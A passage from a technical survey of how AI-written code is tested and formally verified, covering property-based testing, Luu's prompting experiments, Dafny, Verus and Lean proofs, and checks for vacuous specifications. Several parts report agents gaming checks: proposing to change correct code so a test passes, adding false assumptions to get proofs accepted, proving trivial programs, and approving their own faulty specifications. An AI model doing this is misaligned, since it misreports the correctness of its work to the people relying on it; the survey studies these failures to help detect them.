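The second tester had an advantage because it knew rules that the first had to guess. But an agent whose instructions leave out the edge cases also has to guess, and its guesses can reject correct code. A property-based tester that saw only the description caught 28 of the 30 faulty drafts, but it also invented a rule that the Roman numeral "IIII" must cause an error. The rules had to be complete to help. When Haeri and Ghelichi removed the ones about invalid input, the number of faults caught fell from 30 to 6.

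In *Spec-Driven PBT*, Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tried the idea on 25 whole applications that agents had built from requirements documents. Their agent wrote down invariants from the document before it could open the code. A second agent, using the same model, saw only the code. The first wrote 566 tests and found 126 likely bugs, while the second wrote 1,384 tests and found 113. An AI reviewer judged what counted as a bug, and people who checked a sample of 25 agreed that all were real. The two agents' instructions differed in other ways too, so the document may not explain the whole difference in bugs found per test.

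Only 70 of the 169 distinct bugs appeared in both searches. Only the first agent found a bug in a copy of GitHub, where the requirements included keeping every accepted change in a project's history. Its test had several users save changes at once, and with just two users, one change disappeared. The second agent also tested for timing faults, but only where the code's documentation guaranteed some behaviour. Reading the code can, however, reveal bugs that a requirements document is unlikely to mention. For example, the second agent found that an online shop treated an empty quantity as a request for one item.

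In a chat application, an agent with the requirements and an agent without them both noticed that two pieces of code disagreed about whether a member could remove another of equal rank. The requirements allowed it. The agent without the requirements proposed changing the correct code to match the incorrect code, and its test would then have passed.

### Luu's test of 26 instructions

An agent can know what to test and still test it badly. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* (September 2026), the programmer Dan Luu examined what happens when someone with no testing expertise simply tells an agent to use a particular technique. The agents, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had to implement the Zstd compression format in Rust from its public standard. They had no internet access and never saw the tests used to evaluate their code.

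There were 26 versions of the prompt, including one with no instruction about testing. Luu also tried four "skills", files of instructions that an agent can load. Each of these 30 conditions had 80 runs at medium effort and 80 at very high effort, and the main measure was the share of runs that passed every hidden test. Luu recorded six predictions beforehand:

| Prediction | Confidence | Luu's verdict |
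|---|---|---|
| Test-driven development (writing each test before the code it tests) will do worse than other conditions | 55% | True |
| Formal methods will not do better | 52% | True |
| "Make no mistakes" will not beat no instruction | 95% | True; it scored slightly higher, probably by chance |
| The popular ECC skill for testing Rust will not help | 65% | True |
| The official skill for Hegel, a property-based testing library, will not help | 65% | True |
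| The Trail of Bits skill for property-based testing will not help | 55% | True |

On average, about 63% of runs passed everything at medium effort and 77% at very high effort. No instruction did dramatically better than the rest, and giving none at all scored well above average. Here are the 26 conditions, in order from worst to best within each group:

| Group | Conditions | What the agents mostly did |
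|---|---|---|
| Proof tools and model checkers | Verus, Alloy, Lean 4, Spin, Creusot, SMT solvers, TLA+, Kani, ACL2 | Proved or modelled things unrelated to the likely bugs |
| Generated or varied inputs | QuickCheck, Hegel, fuzzing, metamorphic testing, Proptest, "property-based testing" | Checked simple properties, often on random data that the program rejected at once |
| Other testing methods and libraries | Differential testing, test-driven development, rstest, Rust's built-in framework, mutation testing, Insta | Wrote ordinary tests, sometimes under another name |
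| Review | "Audit first", "Audit and fuzz risky areas" | Chose sensible areas but often repeated their own mistakes |
| No particular technique | "Use the best technique", no instruction, "Make no mistakes" | Wrote ordinary tests |

Luu warns against drawing strong conclusions from the order, because the agents used nearly every technique badly. They used Verus, which can prove that code meets its specification, to prove facts about arithmetic and left the actual code unverified. They built a TLA+ model in 159 of 160 runs, but Luu found no case where a problem in the model led to a change in the Rust code. When told to fuzz the program (feed it random data), they produced properly structured data in only 10 of 160 runs, and they found real bugs in half of those runs.

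Many of the ordinary tests would have passed whether or not the code was correct. Zstd reads some data in the reverse of the order it was written. Agents often forgot this, then tested with data that was the same in both directions. Another feature splits data into four streams, and agents tested it with four identical ones, which would hide any mix-up between them. Agents told to use test-driven development wrote twice as many tests but were more likely to get this feature wrong. They rarely followed the method closely. *TDD inside the agent loop* reports the same problem, with agents often writing the code first and the tests afterwards.

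A short skill that Luu wrote in about two minutes scored best. It told agents to list likely mistakes and alternative readings before coding, and to choose checks on which these would give different results. Agents ignored parts of it, such as the instruction to work out risky results again in a fresh session.

The experiment has several limits. It used one model and mainly one task, although smaller trials with the IMAP email standard and others gave similar results. Zstd has a precise public standard, so the results may not apply to projects with unclear requirements. Nobody corrected the agents as they worked, and in Luu's experience a few follow-up sentences often improve their testing considerably. The experiment compared so many conditions that some would score well by luck. Excluding runs in which the theorem prover ACL2 ran out of memory may have distorted its result.

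The findings about skill at testing also soon became outdated. In a follow-up, *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra*, Luu reports that the newer model passed every hidden Zstd test in over 99% of runs at medium effort, so the task no longer distinguished between the techniques. The model also fuzzed with structured data and found non-trivial bugs. On a much harder task, reimplementing the document converter Pandoc, it scored higher with many of the techniques than with no instruction, but again did poorly with test-driven development. Each condition had only 25 runs, and Luu thinks the runs without an instruction may have been unlucky.

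## Formal specifications and machine-checked proofs

The agents that Luu told to use Verus had only a prose standard to work from. They had to decide for themselves what to prove, and they chose facts about arithmetic. In verified code generation, a person settles this beforehand with a formal specification, which states the requirements in a language with exact mathematical meaning. A verifier, which is a program that checks proofs, then decides whether the agent's code meets it. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, call this "vericoding", in contrast to vibe coding. It works as follows:

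1. A person writes the formal specification, or has an agent draft it, and approves it.
2. The agent writes the code, along with any steps of the proof that the verifier can't find by itself.
3. The verifier breaks the claim "this code meets this specification" into smaller logical statements, called proof obligations, and tries to establish each one.
4. If it succeeds with all of them, it accepts the program. Otherwise it returns the obligation that failed, and the agent revises the code or the proof.

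A proof obligation can fail because the code is wrong or because the proof is incomplete, and the agent has to work out which.

### The bank transfer in Dafny

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. Here is a specification of the bank's transfer function. It represents the balances of accounts A, B and C as a list, such as [100, 50, 0].

```
method Transfer(before: seq<nat>, payer: nat, payee: nat, amount: nat)
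  returns (after: seq<nat>, paid: bool)
  requires payer < |before| && payee < |before|
  requires payer != payee
  requires amount > 0
  ensures paid <==> amount <= before[payer]
  ensures paid ==> after == before[payer := before[payer] - amount]
                                  [payee := before[payee] + amount]
  ensures !paid ==> after == before
  ensures Sum(after) == Sum(before)
```

The `requires` lines are preconditions and the `ensures` lines are postconditions.

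- The first two lines name the inputs and results. `before` and `after` are the lists of balances, and `paid` reports whether the transfer went through. The type `nat` admits only whole numbers from zero up, so no balance can be negative.
- The first `requires` line means that both accounts exist. Dafny numbers the entries of a list from 0, and `|before|` is the length of the list.
- The next two exclude transfers from an account to itself and transfers of nothing.
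- `paid <==> amount <= before[payer]` means that the bank pays exactly when the payer has enough money. This rules out overdrafts, and also a program that refuses every request.
- The `paid ==>` line, which runs over two rows, means that after a payment the new list is the old one with two entries changed. Every other account keeps its balance, so this line includes the frame condition.
- `!paid ==> after == before` means that a refusal changes nothing.
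- The last line is conservation of money. `Sum` is a short function that adds up a list, and the author of the specification has to define it too.

Suppose the agent's first version subtracts the amount without checking the balance. A payment of 130 from A would leave −30, which is not a `nat`, so the verifier reports that it can't prove the subtraction is valid. The agent adds a check but writes `amount < before[payer]`. The verifier now reports that it can't prove the first `ensures` line, because the program would refuse a payment of 100 from a customer with a balance of 100. A test would catch this mistake only if it used an amount equal to the balance.

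With `<=` in place of `<`, the only obligation left is the one about the sum. The verifier can't automatically prove how two changes affect the total of a list of unknown length, so the agent supplies a lemma (a small theorem used in a larger proof) stating that changing one entry from x to y changes the sum by y − x. Dafny checks the lemma by induction on the length of the list. The agent then applies it once for each of the two balances that change.

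The verifier can also expose a mistake in the specification. Without the line `payer != payee`, the `paid ==>` line would require the same result as the faulty program, which paid 30 from A to A and raised the total to 180, but the last line requires a total of 150. No program can satisfy both lines, so the verifier would reject every attempt until somebody noticed the contradiction.

The verifier can't detect a missing requirement. The specification doesn't mention retried requests, power failures or simultaneous transfers. The preconditions are also enforced only for callers that the verifier has checked. If a web server written in another language passes the same account twice, the proof doesn't apply.

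Verus uses similar `requires` and `ensures` lines for Rust programs. A version with Rust's 64-bit numbers would also need the condition that the payee's new balance is at most 2⁶⁴ − 1.

### What people still have to trust

Anyone who relies on such a proof is trusting the verifier, the compiler, the assumptions behind the proof and the specification itself.

Dafny and Verus pass their proof obligations to an automatic solver called Z3. According to slides from the Topos Institute, Verus users have to trust about two million lines of code across Verus, Z3, Rust and the libraries, and Z3 doesn't give Verus a proof that another program could check. Lean and Rocq, another proof language, instead use a comparatively small program called the kernel to check the finished proof, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a language model wrote it.

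A proof about source code doesn't cover mistakes the compiler makes when translating that code. One remedy is to prove properties of the compiled program. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes such a proof for a complete Linux program on x86 processors, the type in most PCs. People who rely on the proof don't have to trust the compiler, but they do need an accurate mathematical model of the processor's instructions.

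The assumptions behind a proof can be hard to find. In Lean, an axiom is a statement that the kernel accepts without proof, and a large project may contain several. The Ethereum Foundation catalogued the assumptions behind an announced verification of SP1, a system that proves that other programs ran correctly. Some were standard, such as the correctness of Lean's kernel. Others were specific to SP1, such as the consistency of its memory and the correctness of certain lookup tables. An agent can also add an assumption to get its proof accepted, and if that assumption is false, every proof obligation follows from it. Bursuc and colleagues therefore scanned each answer for such tricks before running the verifier.

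No verifier can close the requirement gap. Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, doubts that a better programming language could either, because whether a specification suits its purpose usually depends on the world outside the program.

### What lean-zip's theorem covers

Lean-zip, a compression program written in Lean, has a theorem that seems to cover everything a user wants. For any data smaller than one gigabyte and any compression level,

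decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.

The theorem means that compressing data never loses any of it. But it would also hold if both functions returned their input unchanged, so that a 10 MB file "compressed" to 10 MB and was recovered intact.

Also requiring the compressed file to always be smaller would make the specification impossible to meet. There are 2ⁿ files of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter files, including the empty one. If every n-bit file got shorter, at least two would have the same compressed version, and the program couldn't restore both. A specification can require the output to follow the standard zlib format, so that other programs can read it. It is easier to measure how much a program shrinks ordinary files than to define how much it should.

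Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes how AI agents repeatedly rewrote lean-zip to make it faster, while Lean rechecked the proof after each change. The proof let the agents try changes that a careful engineer might have avoided. In one benchmark on 212 MB of files, lean-zip finished compressing in 4.57 seconds, while a Rust program took 5.77. Other libraries were still faster, and lean-zip used more memory. If speed and this theorem had been the only criteria, a program that returned its input unchanged would have won easily, much as the database that stored no values did, so the benchmark also has to measure output size.

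The proof has held up well in testing. Over a weekend, a programmer had a Claude agent run lean-zip on more than 105 million generated inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the code generated from Lean, but it found two bugs. One was in a part of the program that nobody had written a specification for, and it let an attacker make the program unusable. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting C++ code whose correctness every proof about a running Lean program depends on.

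### An inventory with one item left

Some tools check a description of the design instead of the code. The difference is easy to see in an experiment that Eisele (2026), in *Formal Verification for AI-Generated Java*, carried out with a coding agent. The rule was that stock must never become negative. The first Java version checked that stock was above zero and then subtracted one. As with the shared account that ended at −60, two callers can take these steps in an order that breaks the rule:

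1. Stock is 1. Caller A reads 1 and passes the check.
2. Caller B also reads 1 and passes the check.
3. Caller A subtracts one, leaving 0.
4. Caller B subtracts one, leaving −1.

Both callers have now reserved the same item. Eisele had the agent write a TLA+ model of the reservations and a proof in Lean, alongside the Java tests.

| Check | What it examined | What it established | What it left out |
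|---|---|---|---|
| TLA+ model | The possible orders of steps in a small model | Two callers can both reserve the last item | The Java code; larger models |
| Lean proof | The rule "if stock is positive, subtract one; otherwise leave it alone" | The rule never makes stock negative | The Java code; a second caller |
| Java tests | The Java code, on chosen inputs and orders | The failing order really produces −1 | Other inputs and orders |

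The Lean proof has two cases. If stock is positive, it is at least 1, so subtracting one leaves at least 0. If it is 0, it stays at 0. The proof holds for any amount of stock, but the Java program could reach −1 because caller B applied the rule to an out-of-date number. A correct program has to make the check and the subtraction a single step.

If another agent later splits that step in two again, the TLA+ model and the Lean proof will still pass, because neither tool reads the Java code. Only the Java tests could detect the change. To make that failure repeatable, Eisele wrote a test that holds both callers after the check and releases them together. A Dafny proof, by contrast, applies to the code that Dafny compiles, so changing the code means checking the proof again.

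Checking a design is still useful because it can find this kind of mistake before anyone writes the program. But somebody has to make sure the code follows the design. Eisele adds that when one agent writes the code, the model and the theorem, it can put the same misunderstanding into all three.

### From small functions to distributed databases

In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues measured how well ordinary language models could write code and proofs together. One task was to write code that adds two binary numbers, each stored as a list of zeros and ones with the least significant digit first. The specification requires the result to be a valid list whose value is the sum of the two inputs. For [1, 1] and [1, 0, 1], which are 3 and 5, an acceptable answer is [0, 0, 0, 1], or 8.

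The models usually had five attempts at each task and saw the verifier's error messages between attempts. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny's solver does much of the proving automatically, but the task sets also differed between languages, so the percentages don't reflect the languages alone. Adding a plain-language description made no significant difference. The team checked a sample by hand and found that a handful of the specifications had trivial solutions.

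In *Inductive Deductive Synthesis*, Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) report that their system solved 176 of 189 tasks on VERINA, a set of small programs in Lean, where the best earlier system had solved 38. They also report that it solved 65 of 77 tasks on AlgoVeri, up from 31, and all 62 on CloverBench.

The team, from the same Berkeley group as Jitskit, also gave its system, IDS, the much larger task of writing seven key-value stores that keep copies of the data on several machines. Each had a formal specification of what clients may see. Under "read your writes", for example, a client that has saved a value must see that write in its own later reads, whichever machine replies.

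IDS writes the code and the proof together. An agent adds a piece of the program and the matching part of the proof, marking whatever is unfinished with a placeholder. Rocq checks the incomplete version, so the agent learns early whether a design is failing. If the agent gets stuck, another agent suggests a lemma or a completely different design. In one case, IDS had put all of a machine's data into a single object, and the proof stalled because it had to cover every key and message at once. IDS started again with a small table for each key, which split the proof into one easy case per key.

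IDS succeeded on all seven specifications, taking an average of 6.9 hours and costing an average of $106 for each. With the same prompt and budget, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 each succeeded on two. An earlier team of experts had needed nine to twelve months to write a proof for one of the seven. When the researchers made IDS finish the code before starting the proof, the simplest specification was the only one on which it succeeded in most runs.

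Requiring a proof mattered more than writing the specification formally. In a separate test, Codex wrote 100 programs for each of four properties, and the team checked the best one for each. Codex got none of the four right when given a paragraph of plain language, and one right when given the formal specification but not required to prove anything.

IDS also needs a script that inspects the finished proofs. Without the script, only 7 of 21 runs produced a genuine proof. Nine left something unproved, and five proved a program that satisfied the specification trivially, such as a store that refused every write.

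People wrote the specifications, and an expert needed a few days to write six of them. The specifications don't cover recovery from faults or adding machines while the store is running, so a store could meet its specification and still lose acknowledged writes in a power failure. The team also assumes that the tools that turn the Rocq code into a running program are correct.

### Proofs for 123 existing libraries

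Few companies would rewrite their existing software in Dafny or Rocq to get a proof. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem showed that rewriting may not be necessary. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

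The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software with generated inputs. Each test calls the library through a particular entry point, and the team turned these tests into formal specifications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the specifications require the program to exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

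OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes proofs totalling about 180 million lines of Rocq. A compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

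This result matters because memory errors are a common way for attackers to take over a computer. But the property is much narrower than correctness. An image library that decoded every photograph as a black rectangle would satisfy it, unless the test contained an assertion about the picture. The guarantee also covers only the 239 entry points that the team specified. It doesn't cover programs with several threads, libraries that a program loads while running, or faulty hardware. The proofs apply to code compiled for RISC-V processors, so they don't directly cover the x86 version on an ordinary PC.

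The project included two attempts at full correctness. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the published zlib standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved in Verus that it matches a formal description of Python's behaviour. The proof would not reveal errors in the description itself, so the team checked it against real Python by running more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the usual one. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and OpenNET reports that the remaining differences were known edge cases.

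In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind proved deeper properties of the compiled code of libsignal, a widely used program that encrypts messages in the Signal app. One is forward secrecy, which means that somebody who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages. People guided an agent that wrote the specifications in Lean, and other agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. Nobody has to read the proof, because Lean checks it, but people must still trust the specifications and processor model, which total about 26,000 lines.

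### Reviewing intent instead of code

GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, built the prototype *PDD Kit* (2026) with Microsoft Research to bring this method to ordinary teams. With the kit, reviewers check the intended behaviour before the agent starts, instead of reading every line of the finished code.

A team might begin with the sentence "Only admin accounts get admin tokens." The kit reads the existing code, asks the questions a careful reviewer would ask and records the answers in a document called the intent artifact, which also lists the proof's assumptions, such as that an outside encryption library works correctly. After two reviewers approve the plan, the parts that can be formalised become `ensures` clauses in Verus. The agent writes the code, Verus checks the proof, and tests cover the rest. If two requirements contradict each other, the question goes back to the team. The final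 code comes with a receipt that lists which results were proved and which were tested.

GitHub Next is right to put people at the start, because a model that writes its own specification tends to choose statements that rule out almost nothing, which the group calls "vibe verification". Intent supplied by the team can also be too weak. For example, a service that never issues any admin tokens obeys the sentence above. Somebody also has to check that the Verus clauses mean the same as the sentence, and a reviewer who can't read Verus depends on the kit for that. GitHub Next has published no measurements yet, and it describes its diagram of where people's time goes as only illustrative.

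### Whether cheap proofs will make this mainstream

Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, gives three reasons for the recent interest in verification. People understand less of the code that agents write, agents make proofs much easier to produce, and once writing code is fast, the remaining gains are in correctness. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, thinks AI has already made formal verification mainstream, but warns that people mean many different things when they call a system "formally verified". The label could apply both to a library that never crashes and to an interpreter that follows its language exactly.

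AI agents have made machine-checked proofs faster to write. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that the verified operating-system kernel seL4 took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, while an AI agent wrote a 7,800-line proof about a compiler in about 96 hours. At seL4's pace, one person would have needed more than nine months to write that many lines, although lines of proof vary a lot in difficulty.

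When proofs take less work, specifications don't become easier to write to the same degree. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck is now choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells this kind of work, but the IDS specifications also took a few days of expert effort, which supports their argument. Agents can help draft specifications. ScienceToStartup summarises a 2026 study in which Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems in a benchmark called CLEVER. But each of those problems comes with a description of a single function, and a team usually has less than that when it starts designing a product.

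Some requirements may never have a useful formal version. A shop's developers can prove that refunds never exceed payments, but they have no formula for whether customers find the checkout page easy to use. GitHub Next leaves such judgements to people. Many products consist largely of features that need these judgements, and proofs can cover only the underlying parts, such as payments and access rights.

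Sources disagree more sharply about whether users need expertise. GitHub Next promises that users of its kit need no background in formal methods. In *To save software engineering from LLMs, we need a mainstream verifiable language*, Hansen (2026) calls the hope that people can create verified code without understanding the fundamentals "pure cope". Hansen argues that good proof tools and language models will not be enough unless working engineers know that verified code is possible and are comfortable asking for it. Luu's first experiment supports this to some extent, since agents simply told to use a proof tool produced worse results than agents given no instruction about testing.

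Lorica thinks most teams aren't ready to verify whole applications and suggests they start by using formal methods to find bugs. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, did this with a few short prompts to Claude and got 16 proposed fixes for one of the company's software kits. Tolmach and Klaus consider the bugs real and the method excellent, but point out that finding bugs doesn't prove the rest of the code is correct.

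For now, full proofs make most sense for code whose purpose is stable and can be stated briefly, such as compression, encryption or a ledger. Agents increasingly write these proofs. Reading the specification takes less training than Hansen's argument might suggest, and most programmers could probably learn to follow the ten lines of `Transfer` in an afternoon. But only someone who knows how payments go wrong would notice that those lines allow the bank to pay a retried request twice.

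## Testing whether a formal specification says enough

A specification is vacuous if it is so weak that wrong or empty programs also satisfy it. For example, a specification for sorting a list might require only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list would meet that requirement, just as it would pass a property-based test that checked only the order.

The usual repair is to add "the output is a rearrangement of the input". Here is what several programs return for the list [3, 1, 3, 2]:

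| Program | Output | In order | Rearrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | [1, 2, 3, 3] | yes | yes |
| Returns an empty list | [] | yes | no |
| Drops repeated items | [1, 2, 3] | yes | no |
| Repeats the wrong item | [1, 1, 2, 3] | yes | no |
| Returns the input unchanged | [3, 1, 3, 2] | no | yes |

A rearrangement has to contain the right number of copies of each item. The output [1, 1, 2, 3] has the same length as the input and contains the same values, so a rule that required only those two things would have let it through. In Dafny, the two requirements take one line each:

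```
ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |output| ==> output[i] <= output[j]
ensures multiset(output) == multiset(input)
```

A multiset is a collection that ignores order but counts copies.

### Too weak, too strong or contradictory

A specification is too weak if a wrong program can satisfy it, and too strong if a correct one can violate it. Changing `<=` to `<` in the first line above would make the specification too strong, because a correctly sorted list with two 3s would violate it. The verifier would reject every attempt, so the team would at least know that something was wrong. If the specification is too weak, the verifier can accept a wrong program and the team may not notice.

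Preconditions can have the same faults. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a search program that receives a sorted list and a number, and must return the first position of that number, counting from 0, or −1 if the number is missing.

| Fault | Faulty rule | Case that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition too strict | Each item must be greater than the one before | Excludes the valid list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] |
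| Precondition too loose | Any list will do | Allows [3, 2, 3], which isn't sorted |
| Postcondition too strict | The result must be a position where the number occurs | Rejects −1 in a search for 24 |
| Postcondition too loose | Any position where the number occurs will do | Accepts position 3 for the number 20, which first occurs at position 1 |

A strict precondition makes the guarantee weaker, because the program then has to work for fewer inputs. In an example from *VERINA* (2025), a language model required a number k to be smaller than the number of distinct items in a list, although the two may be equal. Any program proved against this precondition could do anything at all when they are. (*VERINA* calls such a precondition "unsound" and Agarwal and colleagues call it "incomplete", so it's worth checking how a paper uses these words.)

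Contradictory assumptions are worse, because they let the verifier prove anything. Suppose one line of a specification requires the amount to be at least 10 and another, added later, requires it to be below 5. The verifier checks the postcondition only for inputs that meet both requirements. No input does, so every program passes, even if the postcondition is 2 = 3.

Tolmach and Klaus cite a case in which an AI system itself introduced a contradiction. Researchers gave it the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 5 × 9 = 45. When the system translated the claim into Lean, it declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so Lean could prove the false conclusion.

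A simple test catches many contradictions. The tester adds `assert false` where the assumptions apply and runs the verifier again. If the verifier can prove the assertion, the assumptions contradict each other. In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) include this check in their tool but warn that a verifier may miss a contradiction, so a failed proof doesn't guarantee that the assumptions are consistent.

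### Running the specification on known answers

A postcondition is either true or false for any pair of input and output, so testers can try it on pairs they already know to be right or wrong. For the input [3, 1, 2], the sorting specification should accept [1, 2, 3] and reject an empty list. Testers need the wrong outputs to find weak specifications. "The output is in order" accepts every correct result, so a test with only correct results would not show that it is too weak.

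Formal specifications often can't run, because a phrase like "for all i" may cover infinitely many cases. Agarwal and colleagues extended a feature of Verus that translates specifications into ordinary Rust code. If i ranges over the positions in a list, for example, "for all i" becomes a loop. Their evaluator first uses the verifier to try to prove that the specification accepts or rejects a given pair. If the verifier can't prove either, the evaluator runs the Rust version.

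They used this to test how well AI agents translate 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces into specifications. Contestants there can try to break one another's programs with inputs called hacks. Some hacks are invalid inputs, which a precondition should exclude, and others make a program produce a wrong answer, which a postcondition should reject. The hacks and the site's official tests gave an average of 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid inputs, 78 correct outputs and 55 wrong outputs per problem. The agents saw only three sample tests, none of which involved an invalid input or a wrong output. They had $2.50 and 75 minutes for each problem, and a specification had to pass every test, including the hidden ones.

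| Model | Passed all tests | Passed the tests with valid inputs and correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% |

The difference between the two columns comes from specifications that were too weak. In one problem, the program had to split a range of numbers into pairs so that the two numbers in each pair shared no divisor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex required only that the two numbers were not both even, so its specification accepted the pair 3 and 6.

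GPT-5.3-Codex could often solve problems that it had specified incorrectly. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which the model had written a faulty specification and each input had one right answer. The model wrote a correct Python program for 153 of them. Its specifications were also inconsistent across three attempts at the whole benchmark. It specified 75.6% of the problems correctly at least once, but only 34.8% all three times.

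All six models are several releases old, so current ones would probably score higher. The three lowest scores also partly reflect trouble with Verus itself, because many of those models' specifications didn't compile.

### Changing a correct program

In mutation testing, a tester looks for wrong outputs by making small changes to a working program. The tester might replace `<` with `<=` or delete a line, then use the verifier to check whether the changed program, called a mutant, still meets the specification. Fonseca and colleagues did something similar by hand when they switched off IronFleet's protection against repeated requests and found that the proof still succeeded.

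Suppose a tool makes ten mutants of a sorting program:

| Effect of the change | Mutants | Rejected by "in order" | Rejected by both requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output is out of order | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The output is in order but has missing, extra or altered items | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| The program swaps two equal numbers, which makes no difference | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 4 | 9 |

Adding the rearrangement requirement raises the score from 40% to 90%. The last mutant still sorts correctly, so no good specification would reject it. Someone therefore has to inspect the surviving mutants to tell harmless changes from gaps in the specification.

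Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025), in *MutDafny*, made small changes to 794 Dafny programs and checked whether Dafny still accepted each changed version, or mutant. They examined 284 accepted mutants by hand and found five weak specifications. They illustrate the method with a program that should return all the items two lists have in common. Its specification required every returned item to be in both lists, but didn't require the program to return every such item. A mutant with the key step deleted always returned an empty list, and Dafny accepted it.

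Silva and colleagues, from an overlapping team, look for an input on which the mutant and the original give different outputs, which shows that the mutation changed the program's behaviour. One program in their collection calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the answer is 462. The specification required only that the result not be negative, so a program that always returns 0 also passed.

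In a test of 3,910 verified Dafny methods from two benchmarks, 85% had specifications that allowed more than one output for some valid input. In the benchmark labelled by AI, 252 of the 359 single-method files marked as strongly specified were weak. People labelled the other benchmark much more accurately, but 19 of the 185 specifications they considered strong were also weak.

A high mutation score can be misleading because a verifier may reject a mutant for the wrong reason. A small change can break the original program's proof steps even if the specification permits the new behaviour. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) notes that a successful proof is reliable evidence, but a failed one may be due to the specification or the prover. For 324 methods, Silva and colleagues' tool produced a score but no conclusive evidence. Among these, 21 weak specifications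 scored 100%, while 61 of the 72 strong ones scored below 100% because of harmless mutants.

### Trivial programs

The easiest test is to check whether a program that does no work, such as one that returns zero, an empty list or its own input, satisfies the specification. In a sample of 491 methods, Silva and colleagues found that replacing the whole program with default values exposed 73% of the weak specifications that their full set of mutants (altered versions of the program) exposed. These replacements made up only 0.6% of the mutants, so it makes sense to try them first.

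A verifier can also check whether a requirement is true of every possible output. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives the example of an AI-written check that a list's length is at least zero, which every list passes.

Tomb and Joshi, in *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, look for parts of a program that could be replaced with anything without making the proof fail. Suppose the specification of a bank transfer requires only that the payer's balance fall by the amount. The proof doesn't depend on the line that credits the payee, so a report that this line is uncovered would show a reviewer that the specification doesn't require the payee to be credited.

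### Proving expected consequences

A correct specification should imply certain other statements, which a verifier can try to prove. For sorting, the output should be as long as the input, and each list of numbers should have only one possible output. *Equivalence Checking of Non-deterministic Operations* (2019) contains a proof of this uniqueness. If two outputs are both ordered rearrangements of the same list, each must begin with the smallest item, so their first items are equal. Removing those items leaves two ordered rearrangements of a shorter list, and the same argument applies until nothing is left.

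Silva and colleagues automate this test. Their tool writes a small program that calls the method twice with the same input, then uses Dafny to try to prove that the results are equal. Dafny analyses each call using only the method's specification, so the proof succeeds only if the specification allows at most one result. *SpecAgent* (2026) describes an AI agent that can run a similar check on its own specifications for C programs and then strengthen them.

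A failed proof doesn't necessarily mean the specification is at fault. If a shop sorts refund requests by amount, and Ana and Ben have both asked for 20, either request may come first. A specification that allows both orders is fine unless the shop cares who gets paid first, and only the shop can say whether it does.

Proving that a specification permits only one result for each input doesn't show that the result is the right one. If a task asks for a list in ascending order, a sorting specification that requires descending order still permits only one output for each list. Silva and colleagues found a specification in a human-labelled benchmark that permitted exactly one behaviour, but not the one in the task description.

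### Reading the specification against the prose

Somebody also has to compare the specification with what the request asks for. *AuXSpec* (2026) contains a good procedure for this, written as instructions for an AI reviewer, which a person could follow just as well:

- Go through the description clause by clause. A clause about the result should appear in the postcondition, and one that restricts the input belongs in the precondition.
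- Work out what each helper function computes on a small input, instead of trusting its name.
- Support every complaint with actual values, such as a wrong answer that the specification accepts.

Helper functions deserve this attention because the verifier takes their definitions as given. The last line of `Transfer` requires `Sum(after) == Sum(before)`. If `Sum` returned 0 for every list, any program would satisfy that line, but a reader who looked only at the name would still think it required the total amount of money to stay the same.

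An AI reviewer can help but misses many faulty specifications. When Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that had failed at least one test. The 19 mislabelled specifications in Silva and colleagues' study show that people make the same kind of mistake. These errors are a good reason to insist on actual values.

### What "99% verified" meant in *Verified but Vacuous*

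The best-known figure on this subject is that a verifier accepted 99.1% of AI-written programs. It comes from Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, who used it to show how little such a number can mean. They separate three questions that a single "verified" rate combines, and call each a surface on which a system can fail:

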